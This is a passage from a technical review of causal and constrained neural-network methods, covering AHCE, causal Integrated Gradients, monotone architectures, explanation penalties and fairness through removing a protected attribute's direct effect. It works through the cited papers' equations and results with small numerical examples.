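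The criticism is sound, but the numbers are wrong because they are calculated from a baseline of 0. The baseline should be 1, the average output when no input is fixed. Correcting this gives 0.25 and 0.75 for causal Shapley values and 0.5 each for DAG-SHAP. An equal split makes sense because $X_1$ and the noise in $X_2$ are each half a unit above their means.

### Adding links among the inputs

Reddy and colleagues measure effects instead of shares. Their method, AHCE (for "ante-hoc causal explanations"), builds the world's causal graph into the network. It adds a "layer 0", in which each input caused by other inputs gets a small function $f_i^0$ that predicts it from those inputs. These functions can be linear regressions or small networks. Researchers who know only part of the graph can add just the links they know.

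Each pass through the training data has two phases:

1. Layer 0 stays frozen, and the rest of the network trains on the recorded inputs as usual.
2. Inputs without causes keep their recorded values. Layer 0 computes all the others in causal order, and the whole network trains on the result.

The loss in the second phase has a reconstruction term that penalises computed inputs for differing from the recorded ones:

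$$R = R_{ERM} + \lambda \sum_j \sum_{i:\,\mathrm{Pa}_i \neq \emptyset} \big(x_i^j - f_i^0(\mathrm{Pa}_i^j)\big)^2$$

In the four-variable example, the links should learn $z = 4 - 2w$ and $x = 2 + 0.5z$. For a recorded case with $W = 1$, $Z = 3$ and $X = 4$, the second phase would use $W = 1$ and the predicted values $Z = 2$ and $X = 3$, which leave out the noise.

In the second phase every input is an exact function of $W$, so the networks $2x + z + w$ and $12 - 3w$ make identical predictions. Only the first phase can distinguish them. The phases can also conflict when the outcome is nonlinear. If $Y = Z^2$ and $Z$ is $W$ plus noise with variance 1, the best function of the recorded $Z$ is $z^2$. The best function of the computed $Z$ is $z^2 + 1$, because the computed $Z$ omits the noise, whose variance adds 1 to the average of $Z^2$.

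AHCE assumes that the causal graph has no hidden confounders, because layer 0 learns only how the inputs vary together.

### Estimating the direct and indirect effects

After training, AHCE uses the Taylor estimator described earlier, which needs the means and covariances of the inputs under an intervention. To set $X_i$ to $x_i$, it takes these steps:

- **S1.** Set the mean of $X_i$ to $x_i$.
- **S2.** Use layer 0 to recompute the children of $X_i$ (the inputs it directly causes) in causal order, and update their means.
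- **S3.** Leave the means of all other inputs unchanged.
- **S4.** Recompute the covariances from the data that result from S2.

The direct and indirect effects that AHCE estimates are Pearl's natural ones, with the children of $X_i$ as the mediators.

Step S3 is wrong for inputs further down the chain because it adjusts only the children of $X_i$. In the four-variable example, $W$ has only one child among the inputs, $Z$, so $X$ would keep its mean of 4 when it should fall with $Z$. The estimated indirect effect of $W$ would be −2, and adding the direct effect of 1 would give a total effect of −1 instead of −3. The proof in the paper's appendix uses every input on a path from $X_i$ to the output, which corrects the error. The error makes no difference in the paper's synthetic data, where every input that $W$ affects is also its child.

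### Why the two effects may not add up

The paper also describes the total effect as the sum of the direct and indirect effects. Under its own definitions this is false whenever the two interact. Let the network compute $f = TZ$, let $Z = T$, and move $T$ from 0 to 1:

| Value of $T$ | Value of $Z$ | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, as under $T = 0$ | 0 |
| 1 | 0, as under $T = 0$ | 0 |
| 0 | 1, as under $T = 1$ | 0 |
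| 1 | 1, as under $T = 1$ | 1 |

The direct effect is the second prediction minus the first, which is 0. The indirect effect is the third minus the first, which is also 0. The total effect is the fourth minus the first, which is 1. Pearl's example of the drug that works only with aspirin has the same structure.

AHCE's published algorithm calculates only the first three of these averages, so the sum of its outputs leaves out the interaction. Including it requires calculating the fourth average too.

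Heskes and colleagues split each contribution into direct and indirect parts that do add up, because they measure the indirect part with the input already at its new value. In this example, the indirect part is 1 − 0 = 1 and the direct part is still 0. We could equally change $Z$ first, which would make the indirect part 0 and the direct part 1. The interaction depends on both paths, so assigning it to one of them is a convention.

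### How well AHCE recovers total effects

Reddy and colleagues compared the total effects from AHCE with those from other methods on four datasets. The table shows the average error for each, along with the reported spread unless it rounds to 0.00. The last column shows results for an ordinary network, using the average causal effect of Chattopadhyay and colleagues.

| Dataset | AHCE | CREDO | Causal Shapley values | Average causal effect |
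|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.06 ± 0.01 | 0.08 ± 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Auto-MPG (fuel economy) | 0.07 | 0.10 ± 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Lung Cancer | 0.54 ± 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.78 ± 0.05 |
| Sachs (cell proteins) | 0.22 ± 0.09 | 1.05 | 0.32 | 0.71 ± 0.27 |

AHCE has the lowest average error in every row, but its lead over causal Shapley values on lung cancer is 0.02 with a spread of 0.33, so that result is not evidence of an advantage. The comparison also favours AHCE by design. The last column measures direct effects and causal Shapley values measure shares, so neither would match a total effect even if calculated perfectly.

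The clearest support comes from the synthetic data, where $W$ affects the outcome only through $Z$ and $X$. Adding $W$'s links to the network cut the error for $W$ from 0.08 to 0.04. The error for $X$, which has no links to other inputs, stayed at 0.10, as we should expect if the links caused the improvement.

A second test on the same data measured indirect effects, and its results are harder to explain. Because $W$ has no direct effect, its true indirect effect equals its true total effect. Yet AHCE's error for $W$ was 0.04 on the total effect and 3.09 on the indirect effect. The two tests may use different scales. If they do not, AHCE's estimate of the total is accurate only because errors in its parts cancel. Averaged over the three inputs, AHCE's error on indirect effects was 1.67, compared with 1.72 for causal Shapley values. AHCE did slightly worse than causal Shapley values on a second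 measure, which compares the shapes of the effect curves. So the evidence that AHCE learns indirect effects, as opposed to totals, is weak.

The Auto-MPG result depends on a graph that Reddy and colleagues drew themselves and checked by asking GPT-3.5 about each arrow. GPT-3.5's agreement is not independent evidence, because it learned from the same sort of general knowledge. The "true" effects also come from adjusting the data according to a causal graph, so a wrong arrow could distort both AHCE and the standard for judging it. Most of the gain over CREDO came from one input, the number of cylinders, where the error fell from 0.11 to 0.01.

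The links had little effect on accuracy for the two classification tasks. On Auto-MPG, the prediction error was 0.013 with AHCE and 0.008 with ordinary training.

### Faster estimates

The Taylor estimator is slow on sequences because an intervention at one step can change every later step. Reddy and colleagues therefore calculate the means and covariances for each intervention in advance, for the training cases or for the centres of clusters of similar cases. For a new case, they use the values stored for the nearest match. They report that this method, which they call binning, makes the calculation 3 to 10 times faster with a slight loss of precision.

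Their timings on simulated flight data vary much more than that. Binning alone cut the standard calculation from 64.5 to 21.5 minutes on one dataset and from 176 to 73 minutes on another. At the other extreme, the running time of one version fell from 18.5 minutes to about a quarter of a second.

That fastest version also replaces the network's second derivatives with $J^T J$, where $J$ contains its first derivatives. This is a standard approximation for the second derivatives of a squared-error loss, but the Taylor estimator needs the second derivatives of the network's output. For $f = 2x$, the correct second derivative is 0, but the approximation gives 4. Some of the error may cancel when comparing two interventions, but this version's speed is weak evidence of how fast a reliable estimate can be.

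### Keeping the causal model outside the network

Reddy and colleagues hypothesise that an indirect effect is identifiable in a network only if the network contains links among its inputs. This holds if only the network is available, but researchers can also train an ordinary network, fit a separate model of how the inputs affect one another, and combine the two. The tests of AHCE do not include this simple alternative, so they do not show that building the links into the network helps.

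Ordinary Integrated Gradients credits each input for its own change from its baseline value to its actual value. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method, CIG, that splits this change into a part that the input's causes explain and a remainder, then passes the credit for the explained part back to those causes.

In the four-variable example, with the average case as the baseline, ordinary Integrated Gradients gives 1 to $W$, −2 to $Z$ and −2 to $X$ when $W = 1$, $Z = 2$ and $X = 3$. CIG credits $W$ with the change in $Z$, and $Z$ with the change in $X$, so the shares become −1, −2 and 0. An extension that follows paths with two links among the inputs gives $W$ the full −3.

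On synthetic data with 100 or more inputs, CIG ranked the effects of root causes almost perfectly. Causal Shapley values came close but took hours to compute, while CIG took minutes. The test gave both methods the true causal equations, so it shows how well they work with perfect causal knowledge. Exact causal Shapley values need a calculation for every subset of the inputs, and Michiels and colleagues note that Heskes and colleagues had tested the method on only seven inputs.

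CIG also handled thousands of genes. In simulated cells, it was the best method for finding the genes that controlled the others. In real blood cells exposed to interferon, an immune signal, it ranked the regulators that respond to interferon higher than ordinary Integrated Gradients did, but was worse at finding the genes whose activity changed most. A method that passes credit upstream will tend to do well on tests that reward finding upstream genes. However, Michiels and colleagues also show that CIG's scores vary with what each cell is doing and do not merely repeat the graph.

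They accept that CIG can credit an input that the network ignores, the drawback that worried Janzing and colleagues, and they say CIG is not meant for debugging a model's quirks. Hidden confounders also remain a problem, because their influence ends up in the remainder and so counts as a direct effect.

Missing or reversed arrows in the graph harmed CIG, but extra arrows did almost no harm. This matters for methods that infer the graph from data, such as *Causal SHAP* (2025). It uses the PC algorithm, which tests which variables are independent, and these tests often can't determine an arrow's direction. In the two-coin example, the causal share of $X_2$ is ¼ or zero depending only on that direction.

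## Monotone architectures and penalties on explanations

CREDO checks slopes only at the training cases, so it guarantees nothing about the rest of the input space. If an expert knows the direction of an effect, researchers can instead build a network that cannot respond in the opposite direction, whatever weights it learns.

### Positive weights

A network's output never decreases in an input if no weight is negative and the activation function never decreases. With one hidden layer, the network and its slope are

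$$f(x) = \sum_j v_j\,\sigma\Big(\sum_i w_{ji}x_i + b_j\Big), \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j v_j\,\sigma'(\cdot)\,w_{ji}$$

Every factor in the slope is nonnegative, so the slope is too. Extra layers only add more nonnegative factors. The earlier two-input network, $\max(0, x + 0.6z) + \max(0, x) + 1.6$, has no negative weights, so we know without testing that raising $X$ or $Z$ never lowers its prediction.

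Flipping the sign of the input is enough for a decreasing effect. If only some inputs have priors, *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) describes a recipe that constrains the first-layer weights on those inputs and all weights in later layers. The first-layer weights on the other inputs can have any sign.

With ReLU activations, a network with this guarantee cannot represent diminishing returns. ReLU is convex, meaning that its slope never falls as its input rises, and adding or nesting such functions with positive weights gives another convex function. For $\log(1 + 2x)$ between 0 and 1, whose slope falls from 2 to 2/3, the network's best fit is a straight line with a slope of about 1.06. The output is convex even in inputs that have no prior.

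Bounded activations such as the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, avoid this restriction. But Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, point out that these activations make training harder, because a unit on a flat part of its curve hardly responds to changes in its weights. Bounded activations also limit the network's outputs to a bounded range, so it cannot continue a trend beyond the data.

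### Min-max networks

An older design avoids the problem by using both maxima and minima. Sill, in *Monotonic Networks* (1998), divides a set of linear functions into groups, takes the maximum within each group, and then takes the minimum over the groups:

$$g_k(x) = \max_j \big(w^{(k,j)} \cdot x - t^{(k,j)}\big), \qquad f(x) = \min_k g_k(x)$$

For an increasing effect, each weight is the exponential of an unconstrained parameter, which keeps the weight positive. Maxima and minima of increasing functions are also increasing, so the output is too. The maxima let the slope rise as the input grows, and the minima let it fall. For example, two groups of one line each can give $\min(1.5x,\; 0.35 + 0.75x)$, which stays within 0.05 of $\log(1 + 2x)$ for $x$ between 0 and 1.

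Sill proves that such networks can approximate any continuous increasing function with bounded slopes as closely as we like, when each input lies between 0 and 1. The proof lays a fine grid over the inputs and gives each grid point its own group. The group outputs the target's value at its grid point when every input is below that point's coordinates, and its output rises steeply if any input goes above them. The minimum over the groups then lies between the target's values at two neighbouring grid points, which are close together if the grid is fine.

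He tested the design on 196 corporate bonds, predicting each bond's credit rating from ten financial ratios. He split the data 200 times into 150 training cases and 46 test cases. The average test error was 4.09 for a linear model, 3.77 for the best ordinary network and 3.43 for the best min-max network. The gain may not come entirely from the constraint, because he started the min-max networks from the linear model's weights and the ordinary ones from small random weights.

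Sill took each direction in this test from the sign of the linear model's weight rather than from an expert, because the firm that supplied the data kept the meaning of the ratios secret. Constraining the network to these signs can reduce overfitting, but if confounding has made a sign wrong, the network cannot correct it. In the four-variable example, a linear model that receives $X$ and $W$ has a slope of −0.6 on $W$, so this procedure would force the network's output to decrease in $W$, although the true direct effect is +1.

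Min-max networks can be hard to train because each training case updates only the linear function that determines the output for that case, so a function that never determines the output is never updated. *Smooth Min-Max Monotonic Networks* (2023) replaces the maxima and minima with smooth versions, and *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) describes a smooth reformulation as fixing the original design's training problem.

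### Lattice networks

A lattice is a table of output values at the corners of a grid, with interpolation in between. For two inputs $a$ and $b$ between 0 and 1, it has four corner values:

$$f = (1-a)(1-b)\,\theta_{00} + a(1-b)\,\theta_{10} + (1-a)b\,\theta_{01} + ab\,\theta_{11}$$

The slope in $a$ is $(1-b)(\theta_{10} - \theta_{00}) + b(\theta_{11} - \theta_{01})$. It is never negative if $\theta_{10} \geq \theta_{00}$ and $\theta_{11} \geq \theta_{01}$, so training only has to enforce these two inequalities between corner values. The lattice can still represent interactions, because the slope in $a$ can depend on $b$.

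A single lattice quickly becomes too large, because one with $d$ inputs has at least $2^d$ corners, or about 268 million for 28 inputs. Deep lattice networks (You et al., 2017) therefore combine many small lattices in layers, along with linear layers and one-dimensional curves that rescale the inputs. Every layer preserves any required direction of effect.

### Recent designs

Sartor and colleagues show that ReLU works with positive weights if alternate layers use its reflection, $-\max(0, -x) = \min(0, x)$. Combining the two gives a ramp with flat ends:

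$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + \min(0,\; x - 0.5)\big)$$

This ramp is 0 below $x = -0.5$, 1 above $x = 0.5$ and a straight line in between. Larger weights make it nearly a step, and the network can build any increasing function out of steps. Four layers are provably enough to pass through any finite set of points from an increasing function.

Their final design has no constraint on the weights. It divides the weight matrix into its positive part $W^+$ and its negative part $W^-$, and computes each layer as

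$$W^+\sigma(x) + W^-\sigma(-x) + b$$

Since $\sigma(-x)$ decreases as $x$ increases, multiplying it by a negative weight gives an increasing function. Both terms therefore increase in $x$ whatever the weights are.

The table shows some of their results. "Verified after training" refers to certified monotonic networks, discussed below.

| Design | Reoffending (accuracy) | Loan default (accuracy) | Fuel economy (squared error) | Heart disease (accuracy) |
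|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 67.8% | 64.9% | 10.14 ± 1.54 | 75% ± 4% |
| Deep lattice | 67.9% | 65.1% | 13.34 ± 2.42 | 86% ± 2% |
| Positive weights, sigmoid | 69.3% | 65.2% | 10.31 ± 1.86 | 89% ± 1% |
| Verified after training | 68.8% | 65.2% | | |
| Sartor and colleagues | 69.5% | 65.4% | 7.34 ± 0.46 | 94% ± 1% |

The new design has the best average in every column, but the differences on reoffending and loan default are tiny. On fuel economy, another recent design scored 7.44 ± 1.20, practically the same as the new design. The comparison also includes no unconstrained network, so it does not show how much the monotonic constraint reduces accuracy.

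*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) returns to maxima and minima with its max-monotone network. Each branch of the network passes the maximum of several linear functions through a small monotone network, and the output is the minimum over the branches. The proof that this design can approximate any increasing function with bounded slopes sets the small networks to leave their input unchanged, which essentially turns the design back into Sill's. The proof therefore shows that adding the small networks doesn't limit what the design can approximate, but it doesn't show that they offer any benefit.

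Another approach is to have an unconstrained network output a positive number at every point, use that number as the slope, and integrate it to get the prediction.

### Checking and repairing a network after training

Researchers can also train an ordinary network and then check whether it is monotone. Certified monotonic networks do this with mixed-integer programming, a method for searching over both continuous quantities and yes-or-no choices. Each ReLU unit is either on or off, and the network is linear once those states are fixed. The solver looks for the lowest slope over all combinations of states. If that slope is not negative, the network is monotone for every input in the range, including inputs that were not in the training data.

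Counterexample-guided learning uses a similar solver to find places where the output moves in the wrong direction, then alternates between training and repair. These methods allow more flexible networks than positive weights do, but Sartor and colleagues warn that the checks can take too much computation to be practical.

### What a monotone network cannot fix

Monotone networks can satisfy some priors about an effect's shape as well as its direction. If an expert knows that an effect is U-shaped with its lowest point at $c$, we can replace the input $x$ with two inputs, $\max(0, x - c)$ and $\max(0, c - x)$, and require the output to increase in both. Positive weights with the reflected ReLU, $\min(0, x)$, in every layer guarantee an increasing effect with diminishing returns, because every function the network can represent has a slope that never rises.

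None of these designs can impose a particular slope such as 2, and they constrain only direct effects, not total ones.

Constraining one input's effect to have the correct sign can make the learned effect of another input less accurate. Suppose a network receives $X$ and $W$ but not $Z$, and ordinary training gives slopes of 2.4 on $X$ and −0.6 on $W$. If we correctly require the slope on $W$ to be nonnegative, the best fit sets it to 0. This is closer to the true value of 1, but the slope on $X$ rises to 2.67, further from its true value of 2.

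### Copying a causal graph into the layers

If experts know which variables affect which, a network's connections can follow the causal graph. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Performance of Neural Networks Through Causal Discovery*, call their version a causality-informed neural network, or CINN. They first learn a graph from the data. Let $A$ be a $d \times d$ matrix of the strengths of possible arrows among $d$ variables. The learning method searches for the best-fitting $A$ for which

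$$\mathrm{Tr}\big(e^{A \circ A}\big) - d = 0$$

where $A \circ A$ squares each entry. The exponential adds up all the paths through the graph, and the trace picks out those that end where they began, so the expression is zero only if there are no loops. Experts then delete arrows that make no sense and add those they can justify.

Next, the graph determines the layers. Variables without causes are the inputs, those with both causes and effects are units in the middle, and those without effects are the outputs. The loss covers the middle variables as well as the outputs, so a unit for education, say, has to predict education. The gradients for these separate predictions can conflict, so Zhang and colleagues remove the conflicting part of each gradient before updating the network.

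In the four-variable example, $W$ would be the input, $Z$ and $X$ would be in the middle, and $Y$ would be the output. Because the effects of $W$ flow through $Z$ and $X$, the network can learn the total effect of −3. If it receives only $W$ when making a prediction, its best prediction is $12 - 3w$, and its expected squared error is 8 plus the variance of the noise in $Y$. For a network that also receives the recorded $Z$ and $X$, the expected squared error is only the variance of that noise.

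Zhang and colleagues report that CINN predicted better than other leading methods on a range of public datasets. Better predictions do not show that the learned effects are right, particularly when the graph came from the same data.

### Editing a curve by hand

An additive model allows the most direct correction because it sums a separate curve for each input, and an expert can redraw any curve they disagree with. In the pneumonia model, where asthma appeared to lower the risk of death, the asthma "curve" is two numbers, one for patients with asthma and one for those without.

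This gives the expert exact control over the input's effect on the model's score, provided that the model has no interaction term that includes the input. But the other curves were fitted together with the wrong one. Suppose an additive model has learned $2.4x - 0.6w$ plus a constant, and an expert changes the slope on $W$ to its true value of 1. The expected squared error, ignoring the noise in $Y$, rises from 0.8 to 3.36. Refitting the curve for $X$ reduces the error to 2.22, but raises the slope on $X$ from 2.4 to 3.11. A gradient penalty on $W$ alone would have the same effect, because the model uses $X$ to make up for the missing $Z$.

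| Approach | What it guarantees | What it gives up | Priors it cannot express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone architecture | The direction of a direct effect, at every input | Any real dips; all but convex functions if every unit is a ReLU with positive weights | Exact slopes, total effects |
| Checking after training | The same, once the network passes | Large networks, if the solver is too slow | The same |
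| CINN | No influence except along the graph's arrows | Any dependence that the graph leaves out | Signs and sizes, unless the loss includes them |
| Edited additive model | The exact curve for one input | Most interactions | Effects that depend on many other inputs |

### Penalties on explanations

Penalties on explanations keep an ordinary architecture, as CREDO does. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, ask annotators to mark the inputs that should not matter. Let $A_{ji}$ be 1 if input $i$ should be irrelevant in case $j$ and 0 otherwise, and let $\hat y_k$ be the predicted probability of class $k$. Their penalty is

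$$\sum_j \sum_i \left(A_{ji}\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i}(x^j)\right)^2, \qquad s = \sum_k \log \hat y_k$$

For CREDO, a prior of zero effect sets the target slopes $\delta G$ to zero. With no margin, its penalty becomes

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_j \lVert J^j \odot B \rVert_1 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j \sum_{c,i} B_{ci}\left|\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x_i}(x^j)\right|$$

If we apply this to the single output $s$, use the same mask for every case and square the slopes instead of taking absolute values, we get the penalty of Ross and colleagues, apart from the factor $1/N$. Kancheti and colleagues call the two equivalent.

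That is slightly too strong, because the choice of output matters. With two classes, let $p$ be the probability of the first and $\ell$ its log-odds. Then $s = \log p + \log(1 - p)$, and

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i} = (1 - 2p)\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_i}$$

At $p = 0.5$ this is zero, no matter how steeply the log-odds depend on the forbidden input. The penalty of Ross and colleagues is therefore weakest for uncertain cases, where a small change can most easily reverse the decision. CREDO's penalty on the scores does not have this weakness.

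Ross and colleagues tested their method on the handwritten digits of MNIST, adding a small grey square to a random corner of each image. In the training images, the shade of the square revealed the digit, and in the test images it was random. A network trained on the original images got 96% of the test digits right. The same network trained on the altered images reached 99.6% on the training set but only 55% on the test set. Penalising the gradients on the squares brought test accuracy back to the original level.

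This test favours the method, since the researchers knew exactly where each square was and could have erased it instead. They argue that a penalty is better than erasing when the annotations may be imprecise. On a simpler set of coloured images, about 50 annotated examples were enough for the penalty to make a network switch from one rule to another, as long as every training step included some of them.

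They also suggest that, when validation data share the training data's confounding, the penalty's strength should be increased until the penalty and the prediction loss are about the same size, rather than chosen to maximise validation accuracy. This may not find the best strength, but it avoids favouring a model that relies on the shortcut.

Experts may recognise a bad rule without being able to specify it in advance. For this case, Ross and colleagues train a network, find the inputs with the largest gradients, and train the next network not to rely on them. Repeating this gives several networks that rely on different inputs, and an expert can choose among them. On the altered digits, the second network recovered the original accuracy.

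### Penalising contributions instead of slopes

*Interpretations are useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) replaces the gradient with contextual decomposition. This method goes through the network layer by layer and splits each value into a part due to a chosen group of inputs and a part due to everything else. The group's part of the output is its score. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) writes the resulting penalty, known as CDEP, as the absolute gap between this score and a target:

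$$\lambda \sum_j \big\lVert \beta_j - \Phi(x^j, S_j) \big\rVert_1$$

where $S_j$ is the group of inputs, $\Phi$ its score and $\beta_j$ the target. *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (2021) notes that the penalty can also apply to interactions between inputs. Unlike the gradient, a contribution can be large where the prediction has levelled off. The disadvantage is that each type of layer needs its own rules for splitting values, which makes the method difficult or impossible to use with some architectures.

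Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, tested both penalties on photographs of skin lesions. About half of the harmless lesions in the data had a coloured patch beside them and the cancers did not, so a network could learn to treat the patch as a sign that a lesion was harmless. With ordinary training, the network correctly classified 55.9% of the harmless lesions without a patch and 79.6% of the cancers. CDEP raised the first figure to 72.1% but lowered the second to 62.2%, while the gradient penalty gave 67.1% and 63.2%.

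Both penalties therefore made the network better at recognising harmless lesions but worse at detecting cancer, which is a poor trade-off for a screening test. The result may understate how well CDEP works, because Heo and colleagues used a different network and measure of success from those in the original experiment.

In 2019, Gupta and colleagues proposed a third penalty, a pointwise loss for monotonic priors. It penalises negative gradients at the training cases and ignores positive ones, so it can correct the direction of an effect but not its size.

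### Steep steps between training cases

All the gradient penalties share a weakness. Suppose the training cases have $x = 0, 1, 2$ and $3$, and an expert says that $x$ has no effect. Consider the network

$$f(x) = \sum_{k=0}^{2} \big[10\max(0,\; x - k - 0.45) - 10\max(0,\; x - k - 0.55)\big]$$

This function is a staircase, flat around every training case and rising by 1 halfway between neighbours. Its gradient penalty is zero, yet its predictions at the training cases are 0, 1, 2 and 3, the same as for $f(x) = x$. If $x$ is a spurious clue to the outcome, the network can use it fully without any penalty. The pointwise loss fails in a similar way, since a function can rise at every training case and drop in between.

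A smooth network's prediction can't change as easily between training cases where its slope is zero. If the slope changes by at most $K$ per unit of $x$ and is zero at two cases a distance $h$ apart, the prediction can change by at most $Kh^2/4$ between them. For example, a rise of 1 over a distance of 1 requires $K$ to be at least 4. Penalties on slopes therefore work best when the network is smooth or the training cases are close together, but training cases are rarely close together when there are many inputs.

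Heo and colleagues make the same argument for a family of smooth random functions called Gaussian processes. They also demonstrate it with a small network that classified points by two coordinates, one of them forbidden. With the gradient penalty alone, the boundary between the classes did not depend on the forbidden coordinate near each training point but curved between the points. Strong weight decay, which keeps the weights small, straightened the boundary, but it also smooths the network's response to the useful inputs.

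### Training on perturbed inputs

Their remedy is to change the forbidden inputs during training and require the same answer. If $m$ marks the forbidden inputs, the loss for one case is

$$\ell\big(f(x), y\big) + \alpha \max_{|\delta_i| \le \kappa} \ell\big(f(x + \delta \odot m),\, y\big)$$

The second term is the loss for the worst change of up to $\kappa$ in each forbidden input. With $\kappa = 1$, the staircase would incur a large penalty, because moving $x$ to the next training value changes the prediction by 1.

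Finding the worst change is difficult, so the researchers try several approximations. The simplest averages over random changes. Another follows the gradient to search for a bad change, but may miss the worst one. Interval bounds give a range that is certain to contain every possible output, but the range can be much too wide. For example, $\max(0, x) - \max(0, x)$ is always 0, but if $x$ lies between 0 and 1, treating the two terms separately gives a range from −1 to 1. The excess builds up through the layers, so interval bounds suit only small networks.

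The table shows accuracy for the worst-performing group of images in each of three tests. The digit images here are harder than those of Ross and colleagues because the misleading part fills half of each image.

| Training | Digits | Plant disease | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| CDEP | 10.0% | 54.2% | 60.9% |
| Random changes | 19.5% | 64.5% | 55.2% |
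| Search for the worst change | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Interval bounds | 47.6% | 73.8% | 64.2% |
| Search and gradient penalty | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |
| Interval bounds and gradient penalty | 95.0% | 80.1% | 65.2% |

The combinations did much better on the digits than either part alone. The gradient penalty made the slopes on the misleading half very small, but it also shrank the slopes on the digit. Interval bounds kept the network sensitive to the digit but left larger slopes on the misleading half.

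Randomly perturbing the forbidden inputs during training works poorly on its own when there are many of them. Heo and colleagues analyse a linear model in which $D$ forbidden inputs each equal the outcome exactly, while the one legitimate input equals the outcome plus noise of variance $1/K$. Training with perturbations gives the legitimate input a weight of $K/(K + D)$. With $K = 10$, that is 0.91 for one forbidden input but only 0.09 for 100, because the perturbations average out across so many inputs.

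The plant result is less impressive than it looks because the test resembled the changes that the perturbation methods train on. The networks were supposed to detect disease on leaves but had been using the background, which the researchers replaced with a uniform colour for the test.

Requiring the same prediction is right only for a zero-effect prior. For any other prior, the prediction should change by as much as the prior does, which again means matching differences instead of gradients.

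### How CREDO compares with monotone methods

Kancheti and colleagues compared CREDO against the pointwise loss and deep lattice networks on two artificial functions, $z = \log(1 + 2x)$ and $z = \sin(x) + e^y$, with inputs between 0 and 1. The effect error is the typical gap between the learned effect curve and the true one.

| Training | Effect error, $\log(1 + 2x)$ | Test loss | Effect error, $\sin(x) + e^y$ | Test loss |
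|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.205 |
| Pointwise loss | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.145 |
| Deep lattice | 0.27 | 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| CREDO | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.104 |

CREDO has the lowest effect error on both functions, but the researchers gave it the form of the curve and gave the other methods only its direction. The pointwise loss probably made no difference to the effects because the ordinary network was already increasing, so there was nothing to penalise.

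The results for $\log(1 + 2x)$ are also hard to reconcile. This function has only one input, so the effect curve is the prediction curve shifted up or down. Kancheti and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between the deep lattice network's effect curve and the true one. A curve with that correlation must have a mean squared error of at least 0.016, yet the reported test loss is 0.001. Unless the loss uses a different scale or different test points, one of these figures must be wrong.

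The other networks seem to have been poorly trained. If the test loss is the mean squared error, a straight line would have a loss of about 0.002 on this function, lower than the 0.01 for both CREDO and ordinary training. The line's effect error would be about 0.04, the same as CREDO's.

A fairer test would give every method the same knowledge. For $\log(1 + 2x)$, that could be "increasing, with diminishing returns", which describes the function's shape without giving its formula. A network with positive weights and reflected ReLU units would satisfy both conditions everywhere.

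## Requiring a protected attribute to have no effect

When a zero prior for race serves as a fairness rule, the network must give the same prediction to two applicants who differ only in race. In causal terms, race must have no direct effect on the prediction.

*Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra, 2022) connects this rule to US law. The Fair Housing Act of 1968, for example, bars race from influencing decisions about selling, renting and financing homes. Lawyers call the direct use of race disparate treatment. Disparate impact is a difference in outcomes between groups, which the law permits only with a justification such as business necessity. A network with a zero direct effect avoids disparate treatment, but its disparate impact can still be large.

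### Race and postcode in a loan model

Grabowicz and colleagues show why with a linear model of interest rates. Let $s$ be an applicant's relative salary, $p$ a score that is higher for postcodes in wealthier areas, and $r$ race, coded as +1 for white applicants and −1 for others. Some clerks discriminate directly and charge

$$\text{rate} = b - s - r$$

where $b$ is a base rate. With the same salary, a white applicant pays 2 points less than anyone else. Suppose that $s$, $p$ and $r$ all have mean 0 and variance 1, that salary is unrelated to the other two, and that race and postcode have a correlation of 0.6. A network trained on these decisions without race learns

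$$\text{rate} = b - s - 0.6p$$

Race now has no direct effect, because the network does not receive it. But $p$ averages 0.6 for white applicants and −0.6 for the others, so white applicants still pay 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72 points less on average. The network also charges people more for living in poor areas, which the clerks never did. Banks once did this deliberately, which is called redlining.

CREDO's zero prior gives the same result. If the penalty forces the slope on race to zero everywhere, the prediction depends only on salary and postcode, and the best function of those two is $b - s - 0.6p$. Deleting the race column gives this function exactly, with no penalty to tune.

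Edström, Barros and colleagues (2026) saw this shift when they tested a penalty based on CREDO in *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning*. In their simulation, the outcome was $-X + Z + W$ plus noise, where $X$ was the protected attribute and correlated with both other inputs. The penalty moved the slope on $X$ from −1 to 0, and the slopes on $Z$ and $W$ fell from about 1 to about 0.5 each. The best predictor without $X$ has slopes of 0.8 and 0.4, so their figures look approximate, but they are right that both slopes fall.

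Removing the direct effect can widen the gap between groups. Suppose $W$ in the four-variable example is the protected attribute. A network that has learned $2x + z + w$ gives it a total effect of −3. Without $W$, the best prediction is $2x + 0.6z + 1.6$. Raising $W$ by one lowers $X$ by 1 and $Z$ by 2, so the prediction now falls by 3.2. In the original network, the direct effect of +1 offset part of the decrease through $X$ and $Z$.

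Results on real problems are mixed too. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021) reports the effects of removing the protected attribute in four policy settings. Disparities shrank somewhat in two, stayed the same in a third, and grew slightly in the fourth, which concerned the mental health of prison inmates.

### Keeping the attribute during training

A simple way to stop postcode from standing in for race is to train the network with race, then replace race with a constant when making predictions. In the loan example, the network learns $b - s - r$, and setting $r = 0$ leaves $b - s$, which is what a fair clerk would charge. *Eliminating Latent Discrimination* (2018) explains the problem as omitted variable bias, the same distortion that a missing confounder caused in earlier examples.

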